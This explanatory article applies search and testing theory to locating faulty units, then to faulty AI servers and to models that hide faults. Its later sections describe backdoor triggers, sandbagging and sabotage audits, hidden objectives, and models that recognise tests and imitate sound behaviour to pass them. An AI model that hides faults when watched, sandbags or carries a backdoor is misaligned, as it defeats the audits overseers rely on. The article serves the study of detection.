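But misses often have a lasting cause. Suppose half of the 10% comes from faulty units the test can never detect, for instance because their fault appears only at high temperature and the test runs cold. Two tests then miss 5.3% of faulty units instead of 1%, and a hundred tests still miss 5%. False alarms can persist too. If a harmless scratch on the casing sets off the alarm, it will do so every time, so a second alarm adds no evidence that the unit is faulty.

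The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, shows how serious such a mistake can be. Search teams first listened for the acoustic beacons attached to the flight recorders and heard nothing. In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, Welsh (2014) thinks this search probably passed over the crash site. French investigators later recovered one recorder with its beacon attached. The beacon produced no signal even when they connected it to a fully charged battery. The crash had apparently damaged both beacons, so more listening would have been useless.

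In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone and colleagues (2014) describe the probability maps they made for the investigators after the failed searches. Because they doubted the beacons, they made an extra map that assumed neither had worked, and the wreck lay in one of its high-probability areas. They concluded that they should have treated the beacons' condition and the wreck's position as two unknowns in a single calculation. Hearing no signal would then have lowered both the probability that the wreck was in the searched area and the probability that the beacons were working. Welsh points out that the team would not have found the wreck if it had ruled out the area as already searched.

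An operator who wants more certainty should therefore prefer a second test that fails for different reasons than the first one. After the cold test above, one run at high temperature gives more information than a hundred more cold runs.

### Which unit to test next

Often the units cannot be pooled, and they differ in how suspicious they are, how well the test works on them and how much testing them costs. Let $p_i$ be the probability that unit $i$ is the faulty one, $q_i$ the chance that a test detects the fault if it is there, and $c_i$ the cost of the test. The rule that minimises the expected cost of the search is to test the unit with the highest

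$$\frac{p_i q_i}{c_i}$$

and, if nothing turns up, to update the probabilities and apply the rule again. It assumes independent misses and no false alarms. After a miss on unit $i$, Bayes' rule multiplies $p_i$ by $1-q_i$ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Suppose there are three suspects. Unit A is the most suspicious, but its test takes two hours and catches the fault only half the time. Tests of B and C take one hour each and catch it 80% and 90% of the time. The table gives each unit's probability of being faulty, followed by its score under the rule:

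| Tests so far, all clean | A | B | C | Test next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 (0.13) | 0.30 (0.24) | 0.20 (0.18) | B |
| B | 0.66 (0.16) | 0.08 (0.06) | 0.26 (0.24) | C |
| B, C | 0.86 (0.22) | 0.10 (0.08) | 0.03 (0.03) | A |
| B, C, A | 0.76 (0.19) | 0.18 (0.15) | 0.06 (0.05) | A |
| B, C, A, A | 0.61 (0.15) | 0.29 (0.23) | 0.10 (0.09) | B |

The unit most likely to be faulty is tested third, because two quick, reliable tests are worth doing first. Unit B seemed almost cleared after its first test, but it is due for another after two clean tests of unit A.

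Comparing two consecutive tests on different units shows why the rule works. Testing $i$ and then $j$ costs $c_i + (1-p_iq_i)c_j$ on average, because the second test is needed only if the first finds nothing. The opposite order costs $c_j + (1-p_jq_j)c_i$ on average. Subtracting one from the other shows that $i$ should come first exactly when $p_iq_i/c_i$ is greater than $p_jq_j/c_j$. The rest of the search is the same either way, so swapping two consecutive tests can improve any plan that breaks the rule.

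Black (1965) proved the rule in *Discrete Sequential Search* with a diagram in which each test is a triangle, as wide as its cost and as tall as its chance of ending the search. Every sensible plan contains the same triangles, and the expected cost is lowest when the steepest ones, which have the highest chance per unit of cost, come first. Lidbetter (2025) writes in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* that David Blackwell had solved the problem before Black.

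Black's proof relies on each repeat test of a unit being less useful than the one before, which is true when misses are independent. It may not be true for a fault that appears only after a unit has warmed up, because the second test may be more likely to find the fault than the first. *The Discrete Sequential Search Problem with Nonrandom Cost and Overlook Probabilities* covers searches in which costs and detection chances change from one test to the next.

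If all the units are alike, the rule means testing each one once and then starting again. Lidbetter gives the average number of tests as $n/q - (n-1)/2$. For sixty-three units ($n$) and 90% sensitivity ($q$), that is 39, compared with 32 for a perfect test. At 50% sensitivity it is 95.

### When to stop

The rule gives the order of the tests but not when to stop testing. In *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, Ross (1968) added a reward $R$ for finding the object. For an operator, $R$ is the harm avoided by removing the faulty unit. Ross showed that if the reward is the same wherever the object is, the best move is always either to test the unit with the highest score or to stop. Stopping is a mistake while the expected reward from testing at least one unit, $p_iq_iR$, exceeds the cost of that test, $c_i$.

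An operator who looks only two tests ahead may give up on a search that is worth making. In one of Ross's examples, an object worth 100 is in one of two boxes, and each search costs 50. The object is in box A with probability 0.4, where a search is certain to find it, and in box B with probability 0.6, where a search finds it 65% of the time. Searching only A loses 10 on average, and searching A and then, if necessary, B loses 1. Allowing a second search of B turns the loss into an average gain of 2.15, because once A is found empty the object must be in B.

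If the operator knows that one unit is faulty, a clean result on one unit always makes the others more likely to be faulty, and continued testing is easy to justify. For sixty-three identical units and 90% sensitivity, another of Ross's results implies that if finding the faulty unit is worth more than seventy tests, the operator should keep testing until it is found.

When the number of faulty units is unknown, a clean sweep has two explanations: the test missed the fault, or there was none to find. Suppose the operator begins with even odds that the batch contains one faulty unit and none otherwise. The last column shows how much finding it must be worth, in multiples of the cost of a test, for the next test to pay for itself:

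| Clean sweeps of all 63 units | Chance that a faulty unit remains | Value needed for the next test to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 140 tests |
| 1 | 9.1% | 770 tests |
| 2 | 1.0% | 7,070 tests |

Ross's example shows that an operator may be right to continue testing even below these values. In *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem*, Chew (1973) studied a version in which the object may be somewhere nobody can search. If it is, the searcher is in the same position as an operator testing a batch with no faulty unit. Chew noted that the best search order was known but the best stopping rule was not.

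Finding a faulty unit raises the question of whether any of the other sixty-two are faulty too. If faults occur independently, the discovery is not evidence about the rest. If a bad delivery of parts caused the fault, other units probably have the same parts, and the operator should raise its estimate of the odds that they are faulty before starting another sweep.

The table's figures also hold only if each sweep has an independent chance of detecting the fault. If the test can never detect 5% of faulty units, the chance that one remains falls no lower than 4.8%, however many sweeps come back clean. Once the chance is close to that limit, repeating the test is almost useless, even if a faulty unit could do enormous harm. The operator then needs a different test, or has to weigh the remaining risk against the loss of a batch that is probably sound.

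## Finding a faulty server or installation among copies of an AI model

When only some copies of an AI model fail on the same input, the cause is usually in the chips, the software that runs the model on them, or the settings. A large operator has many *installations*, which are groups of servers with the same hardware, software and settings. A fault may affect one server or a whole installation. The search methods above still apply, but failures are harder to recognise than a leak from a cracked pump, because a faulty server may return fluent text that is only slightly worse than it should be.

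### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such a search. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. In early August 2025 some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse, but at first the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. By late August they were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to investigate, and it found three bugs, none of them in the weights.

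The first bug sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured separate servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). From 5 August, some short requests went to those servers and got worse answers. The bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load across servers misdirected many more. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. It stayed much lower on the cloud services, at no more than 0.18% on Amazon's and under 0.0004% on Google's.

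These percentages understate how many people noticed. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong.

The second bug was a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English reply might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

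The third bug involved the way a model picks each token from a list of likely candidates. On TPUs, several chips work out that list together. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the list, and added a workaround. Some of the calculations ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could give different results for which token was most likely. In late August (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th) engineers deployed code that fixed this mismatch, and removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the approximate method the software used to find the most likely tokens quickly. For certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), this method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

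Anthropic normally evaluates changes with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. The tests missed the problems users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, especially those users hadn't submitted as feedback. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the load-balancing change.

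An average score can hide a fault like the first one. Suppose the wrong servers answer 70% of test questions correctly and the right ones 80%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall score falls by 0.08 percentage points. If 16% do, as in the worst hour, it falls by 1.6 points, which would barely stand out in a 1,000-question test with a standard error of about 1.3 points. But if testers send 300 questions to each type of server and compare the two scores, the 10-point gap is nearly three times its standard error. Testers should therefore record which server answered each question. Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on its production systems, partly to catch routing errors.

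It rolled back the TPU misconfiguration on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, though that correction took until 18 September to reach every platform. The third bug was harder to trace because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers eventually reproduced the bug in a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors, and sent the code to the developers of the approximate method.

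Anthropic's engineers had confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on 4 September. Complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern, so they rolled it back there too on 12 September. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), ten minutes before announcing that it had dealt with every cause. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reverted the change anyway. Suspicion was enough to justify this because reverting code is much easier than withdrawing a model. Anthropic then switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens and accepted a small loss of speed.

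### Chips that miscalculate

A server can also go wrong without anyone changing its software. In *silent data corruption*, a processor returns a wrong result without reporting an error. The usual cause is a small defect in the chip that may cause errors only with certain data, at certain temperatures or voltages, or after months of use. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) described processor cores at Google that occasionally corrupted results but otherwise seemed fine. Google and Facebook each found a few such cores per several thousand machines.

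Meta (2025) now puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices and attributes the increase to denser chips. At that rate, a server with eight GPUs has a 0.8% chance of containing a faulty one, and a training cluster of 16,000 GPUs contains about sixteen.

Meta screens its machines in three ways. Fleetscanner tests them during maintenance and takes 45 to 60 days to cover the whole fleet. Ripple runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work, and covers the fleet in days. Hardware Sentinel analyses software errors for anomalies tied to a particular processor core, without running tests. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms the testing methods by 41%. In Meta's earlier results (2022), tests alongside normal work took 15 days to find 70% of the faults that maintenance tests might find in six months. Only the maintenance tests could detect the other 30%.

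A sound server can become faulty through ordinary use. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) examines fifteen servers that a cloud company had taken out of production for silent data corruption. The company's checks include a small training run whose results it compares with known correct values. Some servers had originally passed the checks and began to fail only after use in training. The researchers trained identical models on each faulty server and on a healthy one, using settings under which healthy servers produce identical results, so any difference had to come from corruption.

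In the first experiment, three of the fifteen servers made no errors. The worst one got 2.9% of the values wrong in one part of the calculation, while several others made fewer than one error in a billion. The errors often came in bursts, with long clean periods between them. A second experiment compared *gradients*, the values that determine how each training step adjusts the weights, and found small errors in two of the three servers that had looked clean and practically none in the third. A single clean run is therefore weak evidence that a server like these is sound, even when the test checks every value.

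The damage was usually modest. At worst, the error in the gradients was about 5% of their true size. Models trained on the bad servers fitted the training text about as well as the others but ended up with different weights. During fine-tuning on the bad servers, however, a few runs had sudden jumps in error, some of which ruined the weights.

Corruption of stored weights can be more serious, because every later output depends on them. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted the weights of a model controlling a small robot arm while the model was loading. About 28 of 163 loads (17%) ended up with corrupted weights. In 59% of those, the model produced invalid numbers, which the arm's software can detect. In another 33%, it planned erratic movements that differed from the correct ones by more than 100 degrees. The remaining few hardly changed the plan. None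 caused a substantially wrong movement that looks ordinary, which Horvath and colleagues call a silent fault.

But corrupted weights aren't always easy to detect. These faults were all in the part of the model that generates movements. When the team simulated brief corruption of the weights that process images and instructions, about a third of the faults produced a wrong movement that looked ordinary.

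In training, one bad chip can affect every machine, because the machines combine their gradients at each step. If the chip produces an invalid value (*NaN*, or "not a number"), the value spreads through the cluster and can halt the job, which makes the problem obvious. Meta warns that the effects of a wrong but plausible value may take weeks or months to appear. Ma and colleagues cite Google's estimate that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it was training its Gemini models.

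Some newer methods check the calculation during training. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes an alarm that makes the system repeat a suspicious step before changing the weights. The alarm caught 71% of deliberately introduced faults in one small model and 63% in another. It caught only about 40% of faults affecting ten numbers, but around 80% of those affecting 100,000. There was one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps, and a single false alarm is too few to give a precise rate. At that rate, if steps take ten seconds and a real fault occurs once a week, there would be about 37 false alarms for every real fault. This is tolerable if the only response to an alarm is to repeat a step, but an operator who removed a server after every alarm would mostly remove sound ones.

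Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, propose another way to detect harmful changes to the weights, and note that corruption may also look like harmless numerical noise. After detecting a bad step, the operator still has to find the chip responsible. A prototype in *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) locates the exact wrong value and records which GPU produced it. The operator can then compare each GPU's fault rate with the fleet average and quarantine any that is deteriorating. The method works on integer calculations, which involve no rounding, so rounding differences can't set off a false alarm.

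### Removing a whole group of machines

During training, finding the exact faulty machine may waste more computing time than removing it along with several sound ones. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company behind TikTok handles this with a system called ByteRobust. The company's largest training jobs use 9,600 or more GPUs, eight to a machine, and one stuck machine can hold up all the others.

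The same symptom can come from one machine or from the code that runs on all of them. In a month of large jobs, ByteDance traced 41 illegal memory accesses to code and 21 to infrastructure such as GPUs and storage. Of the jobs that hung, it traced 5 to code and 21 to infrastructure. Replacing machines won't fix a code error, because the new machines run the same code.

ByteRobust tries simple remedies first. If an alert clearly identifies a bad machine, the system removes it immediately. Otherwise it stops the job and runs diagnostic tests. If every machine passes, it restarts the job in case the fault was temporary, and if the job fails again, it rolls back recent code changes. Across 19 large jobs, removing machines after an alert resolved 32.5% of failures, restarting resolved 22.7% and rolling back code resolved 9.2%.

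If none of this works, ByteRobust runs a group test. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, it first divides them into six groups of four consecutive numbers and replays a reduced version of the job on each group. If the group containing machines 12 to 15 fails, the system regroups all 24 by their remainder after division by six and tests again. If the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19 then fails, the faulty machine is 13, the only one in both failed groups. This search takes two rounds, whereas halving would take up to five. Like the binary scheme for pooled tests, it assumes a single faulty unit, and Wan and colleagues report that silent corruption typically involves one machine at a time.

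The replays preserve much of the original job's calculation and communication patterns, because a fault may disappear under a different workload. Meta instead repeatedly halves the cluster, doing short training runs until a small cluster reproduces the invalid values. It warns that the fault won't always recur. Nvidia's standard diagnostic tool found only 70% of silent corruption at ByteDance. Before ByteDance introduced replays, it once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the faulty machines. Only 1.23% of failures in the 19 jobs needed a replay, but such cases are slow to resolve. ByteRobust took 71 minutes on average to resolve failures with invalid values, compared with ten seconds when a GPU had become unavailable.

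When a job hangs without an error message, ByteRobust records what each machine's programs are doing and compares the records. Most healthy machines will be at the same point, so the system treats machines in the largest sets of matching records as healthy and the rest as suspect. But a suspect machine may only be waiting for data from a faulty one. ByteRobust therefore removes the whole group of connected machines that the suspects belong to, without working out which are faulty, and restarts the job with spares.

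In a 9,600-GPU job such a group might have eight machines, of which only one or two are usually faulty. In one case the system removed six machines, and several days of testing showed that two had defective GPUs. The sound machines are false positives that can return to service after testing. If seven sound machines spend three days in testing, the company loses 504 machine-hours. A stopped job on 1,200 machines loses about as much in 25 minutes. Removing the group is therefore worthwhile if it saves more than about 25 minutes of diagnosis and enough spares are ready.

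In a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, up to 97% of the elapsed time went into productive training. ByteRobust also uses faster restarts and more frequent checkpoints, so this figure can't be attributed to group removal alone.

### Checking which model a server is running

The simplest check on a copy is a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file. If even one bit of the weights file changes, the hash will almost certainly change. Checking the hash confirms that a server has the right file, but it would have missed all three of Anthropic's bugs because they arose after the model had loaded. Horvath and colleagues suggest periodically hashing the weights in memory, which would also catch corruption during loading. Since this takes time, they propose doing it while the model is idle or checking only the most important parts.

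Other checks compare outputs. ByteDance, for instance, has every machine run one training step on the same fixed input and removes any machine whose result differs by even one bit.

| Check | What it compares | Samples needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the file | Stored weights with the original | None | Anything that goes wrong during or after loading |
| Hash in memory | Loaded weights with the original | None | Errors in calculation, routing or settings |
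| Fixed input | A machine's exact output with the correct one | One step in ByteDance's test | Faults that need other data, temperatures or batch sizes |
| Model Equality Testing | The range of answers with those of a reference copy | About 250 answers from each | Rare faults, slight changes in precision, and prompts outside the sample |

Customers who use a model through another company's service can't inspect its files or chips, and random sampling means that even two perfect copies give different answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, deal with this by comparing two collections of answers. They draw one from the service and the other from a copy known to be right. Let $k(y,y')$ be the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and let $P$ stand for the reference copy and $Q$ for the service. The distance between the two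 is

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)].$$

The first two terms measure how similar the answers are within each collection, and the last term measures how similar they are across the two. If both copies have the same distribution of answers, $D$ is zero. In a finite sample it is rarely exactly zero, so the tester shuffles the answers between the two collections many times and recalculates $D$ each time. If the original $D$ is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the test flags the service.

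With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median sensitivity of 77.4% for changes such as reduced precision and hidden watermarks, at a false positive rate of 5%. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit precision. It could usually detect fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were about programming and the test prompts were not.

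In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that nine companies offered for four of Meta's Llama models. The test flagged 11 of them, even though the researchers accepted both 16-bit and 32-bit versions as faithful. Some differed from the original as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services were among those tested and all passed. He discloses this role in the paper and says the company did not see the results before publication.

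A flagged service gives different answers, but not necessarily worse ones. On a programming benchmark, services that were further apart in the test tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was moderate ($R^2$ = 0.39). Passing the test is weak evidence that a service has no intermittent fault. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, as in the first weeks of Anthropic's routing bug, only about two of 250 answers will come from that server. An operator can avoid this problem by sending all 250 prompts to one installation at a time, but a customer usually can't.

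*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. It combines the results with those of LLMmap, a fingerprinting method meant to identify the model behind a service. At one provider, both methods indicated that the supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official versions. According to the paper, passing does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

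Cryptographic proofs could in principle verify each answer separately by showing that it came from the agreed calculation. But the provider has to generate a proof with every answer, which is far too slow for large models. In one system that Gao and colleagues cite, a proof took 41 minutes for a single prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the larger Llama models in their audit.

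## Faulty units that pass the tests

A defective chip gives the same results whether or not anyone is testing it, but a faulty unit that can recognise a test and knows how a sound unit would respond may respond that way. More testing doesn't help in that case.

By Bayes' rule, each test result multiplies the odds that a unit is faulty by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of that result from a faulty unit divided by its chance from a sound one. If sound units pass 99% of the time and faulty ones 10%, a pass cuts the odds to about a tenth of what they were. A faulty unit that can freely copy the sound response also passes 99% of the time, so the ratio is one and the odds don't change, however often the operator repeats the test. After ten drops of Calvin's weight, each robot still had a 1 in 63 chance of being Nestor 10.

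An operator who doesn't realise that a faulty unit can pass the tests will become confident without evidence. In the earlier example of even odds that a batch of sixty-three contains a faulty unit, two clean sweeps brought the chance down to 1%. If the faulty unit can always pass, the chance stays at 50% after any number of clean sweeps.

Tests can still catch a faulty unit that imitates sound ones imperfectly. If it gives an odd response once in 200 tests on average and sound units never do, ten tests have a 5% chance of catching it and 600 have a 95% chance. But if sound units give the same response equally often, that response doesn't help identify the faulty unit.

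### Separating tests

The same problem arises in hiring. In the 1970s, the economist Michael Spence asked how employers could identify able applicants when every applicant claims to be able. Anyone can make that claim, so it doesn't help the employer tell applicants apart. A degree can help if able people can earn it with less effort than others. Suppose a degree raises a person's total pay by 100,000 dollars, and earning it costs an able student the equivalent of 60,000 dollars and a weaker student 120,000. Only the able student gains by earning it. If the costs fall to 40,000 and 80,000, both students earn it, and the employer can't tell them apart. Economists call the first outcome *separating* and the second *pooling*. Calvin's early tests all ended in pooling, because in each test the sixty-three robots either all jumped or all sat still.

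The tester, unlike Spence's employer, can design the test. A test separates the faulty unit from the sound ones if the faulty unit can't give the response a sound unit would give, doesn't know what that response is, or loses more by giving it than it gains by passing. Calvin's last test relied on the second condition. Nestor 10 forgot for a moment that ordinary robots couldn't recognise infrared, so it gave the wrong response when it tried to imitate them.

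When tests look exactly like ordinary work, a faulty model may have to give up most of the harm it could do in order to pass them. For example, a model inclined to sabotage its operator's code might write good code whenever somebody could be checking. If it can't tell when that is, it has to write good code nearly all the time to hide the fault.

### Hide and seek

Without a separating test, the operator has to rely on chance. In the simplest hide-and-seek game, a hider picks one of $n$ places at random and a searcher may open $k$ of them. The searcher succeeds with probability $k/n$, so opening 20 places out of 63 finds the hider 32% of the time. No search strategy improves on this, because every set of 20 places is equally likely to contain a random hider. The hider also can't improve their odds against a searcher who opens places at random.

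A search can also miss a hider who is there, and misses can be more likely in some places than in others. Suppose there are two places and the searcher gets one look, which finds a hider who is there 90% of the time in the first place and 50% in the second. If the hider is equally likely to choose either place, the searcher should look in the first and will succeed 45% of the time. A hider who knows these detection rates will choose the second place 64% of the time, which lowers the searcher's chance to 32% wherever it looks. An operator facing a fault that hides should therefore expect to find it where the tests are weakest.

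Movement does more damage in a long search. The table gives the chance of finding the hider among 63 places. In the lower two rows the hider picks a new place at random after every look:

| | 20 looks | 63 looks | 126 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put, looks never miss | 32% | 100% | 100% |
| Stays put, looks miss 10% of the time | 29% | 90% | 99% |
| Moves, looks never miss | 27% | 64% | 87% |
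| Moves, looks miss 10% of the time | 25% | 60% | 84% |

Opening an empty place normally rules it out, but a hider that moves may be there next time.

Tests of an AI model often miss a fault because it appears only on certain inputs, rather than because it is in only some copies. A *backdoor* is a fault that someone plants in a model so that it appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, worked with a small model whose vocabulary has 49,152 tokens. That allows about 2.4 billion two-token triggers, so trying a million of them would have a 0.04% chance of finding the right one. Trying phrases similar to the trigger may not reveal the fault either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a 2026 search method that an investigator could use on a model whose trigger was a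 marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment highest, which was a good clue, but none of them set off the fault.

### Looking for implanted behaviours

Researchers have measured how well investigators find deliberately implanted behaviours. Anthropic's 2025 auditing game used a model trained to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. The game included no fault-free models as decoys, so it didn't measure false alarms. Anthropic then automated the search, and its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten implanted behaviours.

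For AuditBench, a much larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to admit to it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied texts for the model under investigation to continue outside the usual chat format.

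The success rate depended heavily on how the team had trained the suspect. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A real investigator wouldn't know which group a suspect resembled.

One of the behaviours shows how changing a model's role can reveal a hidden fault. The model praised the work of Anthropic's researchers without reservation but treated everyone else normally. The agent had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher, so chat rarely exposed the behaviour. When another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

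Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would accuse a sound model. False accusations are a concern because models often admitted to faults they didn't have when one tool altered their internal activity to make them more honest. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3% with that tool.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include sound models. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbaggers, meaning that they deliberately performed below their ability on tests. A second team of three or four people had to identify those two. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. After 160 person-hours, they had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three sound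 models. An operator acting on these findings would have scrapped three sound models and released a faulty one. Some of the sound models had harmless habits that looked suspicious, and the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model too well for the transcripts to expose them.

The investigators then had another 80 person-hours, in which they could also retrain the models. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved sound models too, so the investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from guessing. Taylor and colleagues tested few models with one team of investigators, so the results don't support a general detection rate.

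Faulty models that don't try to hide are easier to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a light version of Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two sound ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to review the results. He identified all five correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each sound model.

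The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid it, much as an overall quality score hides a few bad servers. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The result is encouraging for detecting open sabotage, but Treutlein and colleagues did not train the models to conceal what they were doing.

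Another approach tests how quickly a model learns a fault instead of waiting for it to appear. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, gave each of five versions of a small model a hidden fault, such as failing to mention obvious risks, and trained a sound counterpart for each. When they tried ten prompting methods on every model, collecting 100 answers per method, the faults appeared about equally often in the altered and sound models. They then trained each model briefly on 450 blatant examples of the fault, changing only 5% of the weights. In all five pairs, the altered model took up the behaviour more strongly than its counterpart.

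The method needs no trigger, but the investigator has to guess what kind of fault to look for. The guess can be approximate, since examples of related behaviour were enough to distinguish seven AuditBench models from the original. The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted, a Qwen model's tendency to claim it had run code when it hadn't. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit, so its false alarm rate there is unknown.

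### Models that recognise a test

To imitate a sound model only during tests, a faulty model must be able to tell when it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by asking 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Of the 746 records, 413 came from tests. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

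The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors, so later ones may well do better. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark on which the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acted as an agent. The two benchmarks use different records, so comparing their scores doesn't give a reliable rate of progress.

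How often a model identifies a test depends on the question it is asked. On records from two sets of practical tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but usually did when asked about its origin. Li and colleagues therefore chose the best questions for each model separately. A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, or act on it, so they treat their scores as an upper limit on spontaneous awareness. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

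There is some evidence that models notice, unprompted, when they are being tested. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned such suspicions rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

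A long series of clean tests can be weak evidence if the model recognises even some of them as tests. If a shared fault would show in 2% of real conversations, but the model hides it whenever it recognises a test and recognises 80% of tests, the fault will show in only 0.4% of tests. After 300 clean trials, an operator who began with even odds should still put the chance of a shared fault at 23%. Ignoring recognition would give 0.2%. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence about whether the fault exists.

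### One altered copy, or a fault in every copy

Comparing copies can't reveal a fault in the weights they share, because if the fault is hidden in one copy, it will be hidden in all of them. Investigators need to compare the copies with something from outside the batch, such as an earlier checkpoint.

If someone has altered the weights of one copy among sixty-three, it may be very easy to find, because its file hash will differ from those of the other sixty-two even if it answers every question as they do. The hash does the job of the serial number that U.S. Robots left off, and a good one is practically impossible to forge. It doesn't cover an instance's instructions or memory, which investigators have to compare separately.

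Comparing a copy's files with the original works only when sound copies are supposed to be identical. In the sandbagging and sabotage games, the sound models had also received extra training, so their files would have differed from the original too. The investigators would have to work out what each difference does.

For some backdoors, Khilar's method can find words in the trigger without running the suspect model. It subtracts the trusted original's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token. Any further training affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares these results with those for a few versions of the model that received ordinary training. In one example the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" ranked first among all 49,152 tokens.

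Khilar reports that the top candidate was part of the trigger for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. In a separate detection test, an adjusted version of the method flagged none of six clean models. These are good results on an artificial task, but the method fails against an attacker who prepares for it. Khilar also cites a scanner that does run the suspect model and found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

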